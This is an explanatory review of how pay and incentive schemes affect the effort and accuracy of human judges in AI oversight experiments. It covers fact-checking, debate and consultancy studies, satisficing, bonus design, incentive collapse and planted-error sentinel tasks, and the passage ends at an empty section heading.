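# Effort and pay among human judges in AI oversight studies

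## What do paid judges do in oversight studies, and how is the cost of checking measured?

Human oversight of AI means having people check what AI systems produce, so that developers can catch errors and train better models. Checking gets harder as the systems take on work that their overseers could not do themselves. Research on scalable oversight looks for procedures that let people judge such work correctly. Its experiments need judges, who are paid to decide whether an AI output or a proposed answer is correct. Researchers usually hire them through crowd-work platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where members of the public do short paid jobs online.

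Researchers use judges' accuracy to measure how well people can check AI, and the time judges take to measure the cost of checking. Both measures depend on how hard the judges tried. When judges fail, the output may be too hard for people to check, or these judges may not have tried hard enough at the rate they were paid.

### One judging task from start to finish

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, describes its task in unusual detail. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. In a representative item, a user asks why some lakes are green, and Gemini's answer attributes this to an excess of phosphorus and nitrogen. The judge rules only on the sentence saying that these elements fertilize algae. Three raters trained in fact-checking had already ruled on each sentence, and their majority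 view, which was "accurate" for this one, served as the known answer.

The judges are Prolific workers with no special skill in fact-checking, each hired for a one-hour session. The session opens with a tutorial that explains why the work matters and asks for quality over quantity. Judges must then answer every question on a short comprehension quiz correctly to continue. They read each sentence, search the web, and mark the sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of assessment. There is no time limit for each sentence. Judges may skip a sentence or answer that they cannot confidently assess it, though the instructions discourage both.

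Jain and colleagues grouped the verdicts into "accurate" and everything else, then compared them with the known answer. They counted "can't confidently assess" as an error, so a judge who searched for ten minutes and gave up scored no better than one who immediately chose the wrong verdict. They paid judges by the hour and, in some sessions, offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate to anyone who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right.

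Judges in the baseline version worked alone, but in many oversight studies they receive help, or at least material to consider. With AI assistance, the judge sees something an AI system has prepared, such as search results, a critique or a suggested verdict. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. In a consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the usual design, in which that answer is correct half the time.

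Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both debate and consultancy, collecting 507 human judgments across five conditions. Judges from Prolific chose between two statements about a little-known technology, read an exchange about it, and chose again. Debaters had three turns each and at most 100 words per turn, a limit meant to hold the judges' attention. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not change significantly after a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

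### Checking cost

Checking cost is the time, or the time multiplied by the wage, that a judge spends to reach a verdict at a stated accuracy. The unassisted judges of Jain and colleagues averaged 25.2 ratings an hour, or one every 143 seconds, and 75.1% of their ratings matched the known answer. Taking the majority verdict of several judges, 5.5 per sentence on average, raised accuracy to 80.6% and used about 13 minutes of human time per sentence. At an assumed wage of $12 an hour, a single judge's verdict costs 48 cents and a majority verdict costs $2.62, so the gain of 5.5 percentage points adds $2.14 per sentence, more than four times the cost of the single verdict.

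Time alone is a meaningless measure here, because someone who flips a coin on a two-answer question needs perhaps five seconds and, if true and false items are equally common, is right half the time. Dividing time by the number of correct verdicts doesn't help either. Coin flipping would then take ten seconds per correct verdict, against about 190 for Jain's judges, and would look far more efficient. A fair comparison of two procedures has to hold either accuracy or time fixed and compare the other.

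*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) formalizes the same idea with a model of a worker who hands a task to an AI system and then checks the result. The depth of checking is a number *s* between 0 and 1, and its cost is a function of *s*, for instance *s* + *s*²/2. Shallow checks catch obvious errors, while deeper ones require the worker to redo a calculation, compare outside sources or consult an expert. With that cost function, going from no checking to half depth costs 0.625 units, and going from half to full depth costs another 0.875. The function is an assumption chosen for illustration, but it shows how the cost of checking can vary with depth. A single average time hides this variation because a study records only the time spent at the depth each judge chose. Different pay might have led the same judge to choose another depth.

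### Three causes of a wrong verdict

A judge can get an item wrong by not examining it, by examining it and being unable to tell the answer, or by being misled by what the study showed them. Research on crowd work has long distinguished the first two causes. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods*, separate a worker's motivation, which governs effort, from expertise. Of two equally expert workers, the one who tries harder is more likely to give good answers. They also observe that very difficult questions may lead workers to guess at random. Such guesses look the same in the data as guesses made to save time, which makes the results harder to interpret.

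In the debate study by Carro and colleagues, judges' accuracy on a two-way choice rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but these averages don't show how much effort the judges made. Accuracy would be about 57.6% if 15% of judges followed the debate and always chose correctly while the other 85% guessed at random, or if every judge read with care and came away only slightly better informed. Because the judges began below 50%, random guessing after the debate would have raised their accuracy to 50%, which is about half of the measured improvement. That is probably not what happened, since a judge who skipped the debate would more naturally repeat the first answer, and in that case low effort made debate look weaker than it is.

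How much a judge can check also depends on the study's design. In the experiments on COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges had only the arguments and could not see the underlying articles. A conscientious judge there soon runs out of things to check, so an error after careful reading is due to inability or a misleading argument. Jain's judges had access to the whole web, so they could stop checking too early on any item.

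There is fairly direct evidence that judges can be misled. *Confirmation bias* reports earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result. Jain and colleagues tested several kinds of assistance on the 280 sentences where their fact-checking model was least confident. Search results and selected quotations raised accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. When judges also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, and the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than judges with no help. Researchers call it over-reliance when a person accepts an AI's wrong verdict but would have done better alone.

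Over-reliance may not always mean that a judge was misled, however. Some of those judges may have found the machine's reasoning persuasive, while others may have copied its verdict to avoid the work of searching. Jain and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they showed judges a debate. Accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below the 67.3% measured without assistance. The debate text was twice as long as the next longest form of assistance, and Jain and colleagues thought judges could easily have disengaged and ignored it.

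### Satisficing, from Simon to Krosnick

The standard account of people who stop early comes from economics and survey research. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon doubted that theory could soundly rest on an "economic man" with ample knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to calculate the best course of action. A year later he wrote that organisms instead "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", meaning that they search only until they find an option that is good enough.

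Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, applied the idea to questionnaires. They used the 1980 General Social Survey, a face-to-face survey of American adults, in which about 470 people rated how important it is for a child to have each of 13 good qualities. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and a further 10.9% did so for all but one or two. People with less education varied their ratings less. Parents, to whom the subject presumably mattered more, varied theirs no more than anyone else.

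Careless answers distorted the results as well as adding noise. Across the full sample, valuing self-direction in children and valuing conformity were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12. As Krosnick and Alwin removed people who gave near-uniform ratings, the correlation strengthened to as much as −0.47, much closer to what other researchers had found when they had parents rank the qualities. Some respondents may have sincerely considered all 13 qualities extremely important, though, and a survey of values has no answer key that could settle this. Oversight studies do have an answer key, so researchers can easily count judges' errors, but it doesn't show what caused them.

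Jon Krosnick, the psychologist of that pair, published a general theory in 1991. A respondent may satisfice weakly, by searching memory in an incomplete or biased way, or strongly, by not searching at all and picking any answer that will pass. Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation increase. This is discouraging for oversight experiments, because researchers deliberately choose hard questions and non-expert judges to imitate people supervising a system that knows more than they do. Task difficulty and limited ability therefore favour satisficing from the start. The main thing researchers can still adjust is motivation, which on a crowd-work platform largely means pay.

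### How studies pay and screen their judges

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 papers in which crowd workers made decisions with AI systems. The examples in this table come from the papers it quotes.

| Scheme | What the judge receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | A fixed sum per hour | $12 an hour |
| Piece rate | A fixed sum per completed item or session, whatever time it took | $2.50 for the session |
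| Per-item accuracy bonus | Extra pay for each correct answer | 5 cents per correctly labelled review, on top of $2.50 |
| Threshold bonus | Extra pay only if overall accuracy reaches a set level | $5 for accuracy above 65%, on top of $1 |
| Penalty | A deduction for each wrong answer | 5 cents gained if right, 2 cents lost if wrong |
| Score-based ranking | A prize for the highest scorers | Large bonuses for the two annotators with the most virtual money |

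A flat fee for a whole study is a form of piece rate, so a judge who finishes in half the time earns twice as much per hour. Researchers can then calculate whether guessing pays better than checking.

Some studies ask judges for a probability instead of a yes or no, and pay them according to a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the true answer into a score. One common choice is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false; lower is better. A judge who is 70% sure that a claim is true gets an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by stating 0.7, and 0.30 by stating 1. The rule is called "proper" because judges get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

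Researchers also screen judges, mainly with two tools. An attention check tests whether a participant is reading, for example by telling them to pick a named option. A gold question is a task item with a known answer, mixed in with the rest to measure accuracy. Jin and colleagues describe platforms that use gold questions in an entry quiz, then hide them among the work items, and typically discard everything from workers who do badly. Someone who fails an attention check probably hasn't read the item, but a careful reader can fail a gold question because they lack the knowledge.

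Of the 97 papers Kaur and colleagues reviewed, 83 mentioned base pay, 52 mentioned a bonus and 47 mentioned both. That leaves 36 with base pay alone, although the review gives 41. Eight papers mentioned no incentives. Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb and gave no reason, though a few cited a minimum wage, a platform's recommendation or a pilot study. Only 12 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results, and five discussed how the researchers explained the pay to participants. In one case, the researchers promised a $2 bonus to at least the top half of participants and then paid it to everyone.

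A bonus can also be too small to change much. Kaur and colleagues re-examined *Dealing with Uncertainty*, a trip-planning study that paid £8 an hour plus 20 pence per correct answer. Participants averaged £8.44 an hour, so the bonus made up about 5% of their earnings. They did worse on the more complex trips. The complexity itself may have been the cause, but Kaur and colleagues point out that participants may also have been unwilling to put in the extra effort for the same money.

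The literature search ended in November 2023 and focused on conferences in human-computer interaction and related fields. The counts are therefore a fair guide to older practice in those fields, but a weaker guide to recent debate experiments, which tend to appear at machine-learning conferences.

Kaur and colleagues propose a reporting template as a remedy. Authors would state the purpose of the incentives, the hourly base rate and the reason for it, and the average and median pay participants received. They would also report the average, median and maximum bonus, how performance was measured, and how it was converted into money. Readers could then see what a judge stood to gain by trying. To work out the cost of checking, readers would also need the time spent per item and the accuracy reached in that time, but the template has no field for either.

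## When does guessing or skimming pay better than checking?

Because a flat fee rewards speed and not accuracy, many researchers add an accuracy bonus. Whether the bonus makes checking worthwhile depends on how quickly accuracy rises with time spent checking, how much of the bonus a judge would earn by guessing, and what else the judge could do with the time.

### Choosing how long to spend on an item

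Suppose each question has two possible answers, so that a guesser is right half the time. Checking helps a lot at first and then less and less. A simple curve with this shape, where *t* is the number of seconds spent checking, is

accuracy = 0.70 − 0.20 × 2^(−*t*/40).

This judge's accuracy is 50% with no checking, 60% after 40 seconds, 65% after 80 and 67.5% after 120. Each additional 40 seconds of checking halves the gap to 70%, the best the judge could do with unlimited time. The curve is invented, but other plausible curves would lead to similar conclusions.

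When the number of items is fixed and the judge could earn an hourly wage elsewhere, the judge should keep checking as long as another second adds more to expected pay than the judge would earn elsewhere in that time.

| Scheme | What one more second of checking adds to pay | Best time if the judge's time is worth $2.50 an hour | Best time if it is worth $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | Nothing | 0 seconds | 0 seconds |
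| Hourly pay | The same as a second of idling | Pay gives no reason to check or to rush | Pay gives no reason to check or to rush |
| Bonus of 40 cents if right | 40 cents × the rise in accuracy | 40 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Bonus of 40 cents if right, penalty of 40 cents if wrong | 80 cents × the rise in accuracy | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |

With the 40-cent bonus, the first second of checking earns about $5 an hour. The rate falls to $2.50 after 40 seconds and $1.25 after 80. Someone who values their time at $10 an hour should therefore not check at all, and would need a bonus of about $3.20 per correct answer to keep checking for 80 seconds. Effort depends only on the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer, so a 40-cent penalty for wrong answers motivates as well as another 40 cents of bonus and costs the researchers less.

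### When there is always another item

If the study never runs out of items, checking one item for longer leaves less time for the others. The judge then does best by maximising earnings per hour, which means stopping once another second of checking would earn less than their average second.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used pay rates that show how much this matters. Their Mechanical Turk workers chose between two answers to a question about a long story, with up to 90 seconds to look at the material and permission to submit earlier. The pay was 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer. Parrish and colleagues chose a low base and a generous bonus specifically to discourage guessing. They calculated that someone who spent 90 seconds per question and got 65% right would earn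 $16.40 an hour:

(0.15 + 0.65 × 0.40) × 40 questions = $16.40.

Now suppose someone opens each question, picks an answer at random and submits it, all in 10 seconds:

(0.15 + 0.50 × 0.40) × 360 questions = $126.

A worker who guesses without reading gets the 15-cent base and, on average, half of the 40-cent bonus, or 35 of the 55 cents on offer per question. A careful worker is 15 percentage points more accurate, which earns only 6 of the remaining 20 cents and takes 80 more seconds per question. That extra work pays $2.70 an hour.

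Whether checking pays better than guessing depends on how much of the pay is tied to being right. On the accuracy curve above, with 10 seconds per item for loading and clicking, Parrish and colleagues would have had to add a penalty of about 63 cents per wrong answer before any checking paid better than guessing. Raising the rates wouldn't help if the supply of items were endless, because doubling every payment would double the earnings of both guessers and checkers and leave the best time per item unchanged.

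Removing the reward for guessing isn't enough to produce full effort either. Suppose a judge gets no base pay, gains 40 cents for a right answer and loses 40 cents for a wrong one, so that guessing earns nothing on average. The judge earns the most per hour, $5.84, by checking for about 31 seconds, which gives 58% accuracy. Checking for 80 seconds would raise accuracy to 65% but cut earnings to $4.80 an hour. A study that paid this way would therefore understate how accurate the judge could be.

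### Judges who expect to fail

Psychologists have studied the same trade-off in fast visual decisions, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, describe the strategy that earns the most per unit of time. If the dots carry no usable signal, it is best to guess at once. If the signal is very clear, a short look is enough. Long deliberation is best when the signal is between these extremes, at around 80% accuracy. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, note that people who are worse at a task should answer faster, because looking longer gains them little.

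A judge might therefore examine the first few items honestly, find that reading doesn't help, and guess from then on. The judge would be making little effort, but more effort might not have produced correct verdicts.

People don't follow the earnings-maximising strategy exactly. Karşılar and colleagues report earlier experiments in which participants took more care than their earnings justified, though practice reduced the excess. Taylor and colleagues compared blocks of 40 trials, which in principle reward extreme caution if people care about their total score, with blocks of 60 seconds, which force people to balance speed against accuracy. Their students came at least as close to the best rate of reward in the 40-trial blocks. The students were working for course credit on decisions that took about a second, so the result is only weak evidence about paid judges reading for a minute or more.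 Still, it suggests that many judges will check more than the model predicts, at least until they have practised a lot.

### What the $126 leaves out

Researchers can remove workers who guess. In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, about a tenth of the tasks were easy catch trials, and the researchers barred workers who had done at least five of these and scored below 60% on them. A guesser would typically have answered 50 questions by the fifth catch trial, earning $17.50 in about eight minutes, and would have had an even chance of passing that first check. Guessing therefore paid $126 an hour only for a short time, and workers who wanted more of these tasks had a reason to read.

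Workers can also run out of questions. On a batch of 100, the guesser makes $35 in 17 minutes and the careful worker makes $41 in two and a half hours. A worker then has to decide whether an extra $6 is worth another two and a quarter hours, which is a much less lopsided choice than one between $126 and $16.40 an hour.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, built a model that includes workers' fear of not being paid. On Mechanical Turk, a requester can reject poor work, which costs the worker both the fee and some reputation. In their model the worker chooses the quality *q* that maximises

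base pay × Pr(base | *q*) + bonus × Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*),

where the probabilities are the worker's own beliefs and *c*(*q*) is the cost of producing that quality. Even a flat fee rewards some care if workers think careless work might be rejected, and a larger fee gives them more to lose. A bonus makes a difference only when careful work costs more than the base pay it protects, but less than the base pay and bonus together. With a threshold bonus and a known threshold, the worker either ignores the bonus or works at least up to the threshold.

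Ho and colleagues allow the cost to be negative, to cover enjoyment of the task or satisfaction in doing it well, and honesty can be included in the same way. At $10 an hour, 80 seconds of checking costs 22 cents and earns 6 cents under the 2022 rates. With a fixed number of items, a judge would still check if doing the job properly were worth more than 16 cents per question to them. That seems quite plausible for many people, so the guessing calculation shows only that pay gave judges no reason to check.

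### Checking an AI that is usually right

Judges have less incentive to check when they start from an AI's answer. Accepting it takes no effort and is right as often as the AI is. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of items and a judge who checks catches half of those errors. Checking then raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, so with a bonus of 40 cents per correct answer, it earns the judge an average of 2 cents more per item. If a check takes a minute and the judge's time is worth $12 an hour, each check costs 20 cents. The bonus would have to be $4 per correct answer for checking to break even, or $40 if the AI were wrong on only 1% of items.

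In consultancy experiments, the AI is usually wrong half the time, so the same check would be worth 10 cents, five times as much as with an AI that is wrong on 10% of items. Judges in these experiments have a much stronger incentive to stay alert than people overseeing a reliable system, so the results may overstate how carefully people would check in practice.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for when accepting the AI's answer is the rational choice. Let *P*_AI and *P*_H be the chances that the AI and the unaided person are right, γ the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of solving the item. A person who cares only about the payoff accepts the AI's answer whenever

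*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − λ/(γ + β).

With a 40-cent reward, no penalty and a 20-cent cost, the last term is 0.5, so the person should accept the AI's answer unless they are at least 50 percentage points more accurate than the AI. Even someone who knows exactly how accurate the AI is can therefore over-rely on it.

### Incentive collapse

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. The more reliable an AI becomes, the more it costs to keep people vigilant. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists what a firm might rationally do instead of paying: delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Oversight costs less when people can tell which tasks the AI is likely to get wrong, because they can concentrate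 on those.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability *p*. The worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, at a cost *c*(*e*) that rises more and more steeply. The worker finds and corrects an AI error with probability *q*(*e*), which rises with effort but with diminishing returns. The final answer is therefore correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). The worker knows all of this. The employer can see which answers are correct but not how hard the worker tried.

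If the employer pays *R* per correct answer, a risk-neutral worker increases effort until the last bit of it earns exactly what it costs:

*R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*), so *R* = *c*′(*e*) / (*p* × *q*′(*e*)).

For a given level of effort, *p* is the only variable on the right, so the payment is proportional to 1/*p*. Effort matters only when the AI is wrong, so as errors become rarer, the reward for each one has to be larger. Ordinary gold questions don't solve the problem, because the AI gets nearly all of those right too.

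Yin and colleagues then consider any payment rule based on which answers are correct, including thresholds and agreement with other workers. The required payment still grows without limit, but their lower bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. For a risk-neutral worker, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% doubles this bound, whereas payment per correct answer has to rise tenfold.

Their proof also assumes that one payment rule must sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who changes the rule as the AI improves can pay less. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of items and the judge is paid only if all 100 items in a batch are correct. A judge who accepts everything succeeds 37% of the time, and one who checks everything succeeds 61% of the time. Checking the batch costs $20 of time, so a prize of about $83 makes checking worthwhile. The average payout is then about 50 cents per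 item, compared with almost $40 under a bonus for each correct answer. With a 10% error rate, a batch of ten and a prize of $8 give almost the same cost per item. However, a careful judge still goes unpaid for about four batches in ten, and the employer needs to know the correct answer to every item.

### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks as a remedy. The employer deliberately shows the worker a wrong AI answer on a random fraction ρ of items and pays a bonus for correcting it. The incentive to check then depends on ρ and the bonus rather than on how often the AI makes mistakes on its own.

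Suppose 10% of items are sentinels and correcting one earns $4. A judge who checks and catches half the errors earns an average of 20 cents per item, just enough to cover the time spent checking. If the AI errs on 10% of items, a $4 bonus for every correct answer gives the same incentive to check, but it costs the employer $3.80 per item because it also pays for answers the AI already got right.

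Employers can make sentinels by altering AI answers or by reusing real AI mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered answers are easier to produce in quantity, but judges may learn to recognise them. Judges who can only partly tell sentinels from ordinary items still put some effort into the ordinary ones, but if they can always tell, they have no reason to check anything except the sentinels.

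In the model, a worker who fails to find an error accepts the AI's answer, but a judge in an oversight study might not. When there are only two possible verdicts, a judge could reject every AI answer without reading it and collect every sentinel bonus. In this example, that judge would earn 40 cents per item, twice as much as the careful judge. Researchers can prevent this by paying the same bonus on an equal number of known items where the AI is right. Judges who accept everything then earn the same as judges who reject everything, and only judges who check earn more. In the example, the average cost rises to 60 cents per item.

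Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data with simulated workers who behaved as the model assumes. It matched the alternatives' statistical precision for roughly 70% to 80% less money. That efficiency would depend on real people responding to pay as the simulated workers did, which simulations can't test.

### Do people check less when the AI is better?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Some worked with an AI that was about 85% accurate and others with one that was about 75% accurate, and they knew which they had. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed its recommendations more automatically and made less accurate decisions. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference, perhaps because they had the most to add by thinking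 for themselves.

Pay probably explains only part of this. The recruiters charged an average of $40.25 an hour and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy across 32 applications. If the bonus rose evenly with accuracy, catching half of the AI's errors was worth about 8 cents per application with the weaker AI and 5 cents with the better one. At their average rate, that pays for about seven and four seconds of work, respectively. A recruiter who cared only about money would barely have checked in either group. Many said their main goal was to satisfy the client, and they may have felt less need to check a better AI. Everyone was offered the same bonus, so the experiment can't show how much extra pay would have restored their effort.

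Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found a similar pattern within a single task. In their online fact-checking experiment, people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy they identified let the AI decide those cases alone and gave people the uncertain ones.

Holstein and colleagues tried paying people directly for independent effort. They had 180 Prolific workers identify distorted images, and for each one the workers could accept an AI's answer or solve it themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer, however they reached it. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus another 3 if they had solved the item themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had solved the item themselves and the AI was unsure. People simply accepted the AI's answer on 50.5% of items in the first group, 13.0% in the second and 19.9% in the third.

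Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as highly significant, but that seems to depend on how they weighted the data. Differences of about a tenth of a standard deviation between groups of 60 would normally be indistinguishable from chance. Some participants also admitted choosing to "solve" items on which they already agreed with the AI to collect the extra pay. The payments clearly changed which button people pressed, but there is little sign that they improved people's checking.

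## Does higher or accuracy-based pay improve crowd work?

If workers cared only about money and were sure of being paid, a larger flat fee would not make them more careful, but a bonus for correct answers could. Researchers have tested both predictions on crowd-work platforms since about 2009, mostly with small jobs such as sorting pictures or finding typing errors. Their results looked contradictory for several years, but differences in the size of the bonuses and in whether trying harder could improve the work at all explain much of the disagreement.

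### Larger flat fees

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran the best-known early experiment in 2009. Workers put shuffled traffic-camera images, taken two seconds apart, back in order. According to the Penn Gazette, the University of Pennsylvania's magazine, Watts said in a talk that the experiment used three rates of pay and three levels of difficulty. Better-paid workers sorted more images, but no more accurately.

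The magazine mentions a bonus for accuracy, but *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) describes a fixed reward per task. Yin, Chen and Sun are probably right, since they were building on the original paper. A fixed reward would also make the result less surprising, because it gives workers more reason to be fast than careful. Rogstadius and colleagues, who also varied fixed pay, found much the same in 2011.

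Mason and Watts also offered a psychological explanation, anchoring, which is the tendency to base a judgement on the first figure one sees. In a survey after the task, workers consistently named a fair price higher than what they had received, and the more they had received, the higher the price they named. Better-paid workers thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than anyone else and had no extra motivation to take care. But paying by quota, for completing a set amount of work, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

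By contrast, Ho and colleagues found that a larger fee improved work. They had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread articles of 500 to 700 words, each with 20 inserted typos, for 50 cents. Some workers learned after accepting the job that they would receive another dollar however well they did. These workers found 1.3 more typos on average than those who got only the 50 cents, a gain of 6.5 percentage points.

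Fear of rejection seems to explain the gain. When Ho and colleagues told workers that finding a single typo would secure the base fee, those with no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos and those with the extra dollar found 1.3 fewer. These losses were roughly as large as the gain from the extra dollar. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no effect because their tasks were easy enough to do well for little money, or because their instructions had already shown workers what would be acceptable. Oversight studies that promise judges their fee simply for finishing may therefore remove one of their reasons to read carefully.

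### How large does a bonus have to be?

Other proofreaders in the same experiment could earn the extra dollar only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found. They found 1.3 more typos than workers with no bonus, the same gain as workers who received the dollar unconditionally, but cost an average of 97 cents each instead of $1.50. Each additional typo cost about 36 cents with the threshold and 77 cents without it. The statistical evidence is only moderately strong, with a *p*-value of about 0.04, but a second run with new workers gave almost the same gain, 1.2 typos.

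In that second run, Ho and colleagues also varied the threshold. Requiring 25% of the typos worked about as well as requiring 75%. Requiring all of them produced no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers with a target of "at least 5 typos" found 1.9 fewer than those with a target of 25% of what others found, even though 25% of the 20 typos is also 5. The workers didn't know how many typos there were, so those with the percentage target may have kept going to be safe.

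The size of the bonus mattered more. Workers offered a 5-cent bonus on top of the 50-cent fee did no better than those offered no bonus. Across bonuses from zero to $1, each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more typos found, and most of the gain came before the bonus reached $1.

This pattern helps explain why Shaw, Horton and Chen found little difference in quality when they compared 14 financial and social incentive schemes in 2011, on a task that involved analysing online content. Some schemes rewarded good answers, others punished bad ones, and some judged answers by whether other workers agreed. But the accuracy bonuses were only 3 cents on a base of 30 cents, similar to the 5-cent bonus that failed in the proofreading experiment.

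Two of the schemes produced better work, and both tied a worker's pay to other workers' responses. In one, workers lost money if their answers disagreed with other people's. The experiment tested so many schemes that one success could easily be luck, and two are only somewhat more convincing. Rewarding agreement is also especially risky in oversight research, because a persuasive but wrong argument may mislead most judges the same way, and a judge who spots the error would then lose money for reporting it.

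Yin, Chen and Sun tested bonuses that were large compared with the base pay. Workers did two tasks in a row, each paying 1 cent plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for good performance. In one version, they clicked alternating buttons as often as possible in three minutes. In the other, they looked for five differences between two pictures. When both tasks carried the same bonus, workers offered 32 cents did about as well as those offered 4 cents, and spent about as long on the pictures.

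The bonuses may still have had an effect, but the experiment can't show whether they did, because every worker was offered one. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay and may already have drawn out all the effort workers were willing to make.

Changing the bonus between the two tasks did affect workers. Those whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents spent about 95 seconds longer on the second pair of pictures, relative to their first, than those who stayed at 4 cents. By the same comparison, they also found 0.30 more of the five differences. A cut had a larger effect on the number of differences found. When the bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents, that number dropped by 0.62 relative to workers who stayed at 4 cents, although both groups had the same bonus for the second pair.

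Yin and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, meaning that workers judged the second bonus against the first. They excluded about a fifth of participants because they could not correctly recall how the two bonuses compared, so the results describe people who had noticed the change. If judges react the same way, two groups paid different rates may perform alike when each knows only its own rate, even though the same people would work harder after a raise. Moving judges from one rate to another would produce a larger effect, but part of it would be a reaction to the change itself.

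### Which workers respond?

These average gains don't show which workers improved. In *Bonus or Not?*, Yin and Chen (2015) tried to give bonuses to the workers most likely to respond to them. Workers searched nine grids of letters for repeated appearances of a target word, earning 5 cents per grid. On some grids they could earn another 5 cents by finding at least 9 of the 11 appearances.

Yin and Chen first trained a statistical model on 50 workers. The model used a worker's results so far to estimate which of two hidden states the worker was in and how a bonus would change the next result. Yin and Chen then tested six ways of allocating bonuses, each with 50 new workers. With a good answer valued at 15 cents, the researchers got a better return from offering no bonuses than from offering them on every grid or on a random half of the grids. Their best targeted scheme gave a return 27% higher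 than offering none.

It worked mainly by concentrating bonus offers on workers who were doing badly. Workers who did well on more than half of the nine grids were offered a bonus on about 0.5 grids on average, and the rest on about six. One worker whom Yin and Chen call "diligent" did well throughout without any bonus, while a "lazy" one received repeated offers. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, summarise Yin and Chen as finding that pay mostly changes the behaviour of moderately engaged workers and makes little difference to the most and least engaged.

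Labeling workers "diligent" or "lazy" by their results assumes that poor results come from low effort. That is reasonable for a word search, since anyone who can read can eventually find the word. On a hard judging task, the same algorithm would also offer bonuses to conscientious people who couldn't tell which answer was right, and the bonuses wouldn't make them more accurate. A uniform bonus may also barely raise average accuracy if most judges are already trying and a few never will, even if low effort by those few causes many of the errors.

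### Very small and very large payments

Economists studied these questions in laboratories long before crowd work existed. The standard review, Camerer and Hogarth's *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Economics Experiments* (1999), covers 74 papers. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of it, paying for performance raised average results on tasks where more effort helps, such as recalling items, clerical coding and some kinds of problem-solving.

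Very small payments can make performance worse. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 questions from IQ tests. A sufficiently large bonus for correct answers raised scores, but students offered a very small one did worse than students offered none. A common explanation, which psychologists dispute, is that a token payment weakens people's own reasons for doing well, such as pride or enjoyment, and is too small to make up for the loss. The 5-cent bonus in the proofreading experiment did no visible harm, so a small bonus may simply have no effect. Either way, adding a few pennies per correct answer is not enough for an oversight study to test whether pay matters.

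Very large payments don't guarantee accuracy either. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave students in Nairobi problems known to produce systematic reasoning errors. In one, people estimate a probability and often neglect how common something is to begin with. In another, the intuitive answer is wrong. When students could earn more than a month's income, they took about 40% longer to answer than without incentives, but their accuracy improved only slightly or not at all.

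These students were clearly trying, so a lack of effort can't explain most of their errors. Thinking longer doesn't help much if a person keeps using the wrong method and has no sign that it is wrong. A similar result in an oversight study would mean that checking took 40% longer with almost no gain in accuracy. Yin and colleagues also mention experiments by Ariely and colleagues in which excessively large rewards made performance worse, so a bigger bonus is not always a better test of what people can do.

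### Effort-responsive tasks

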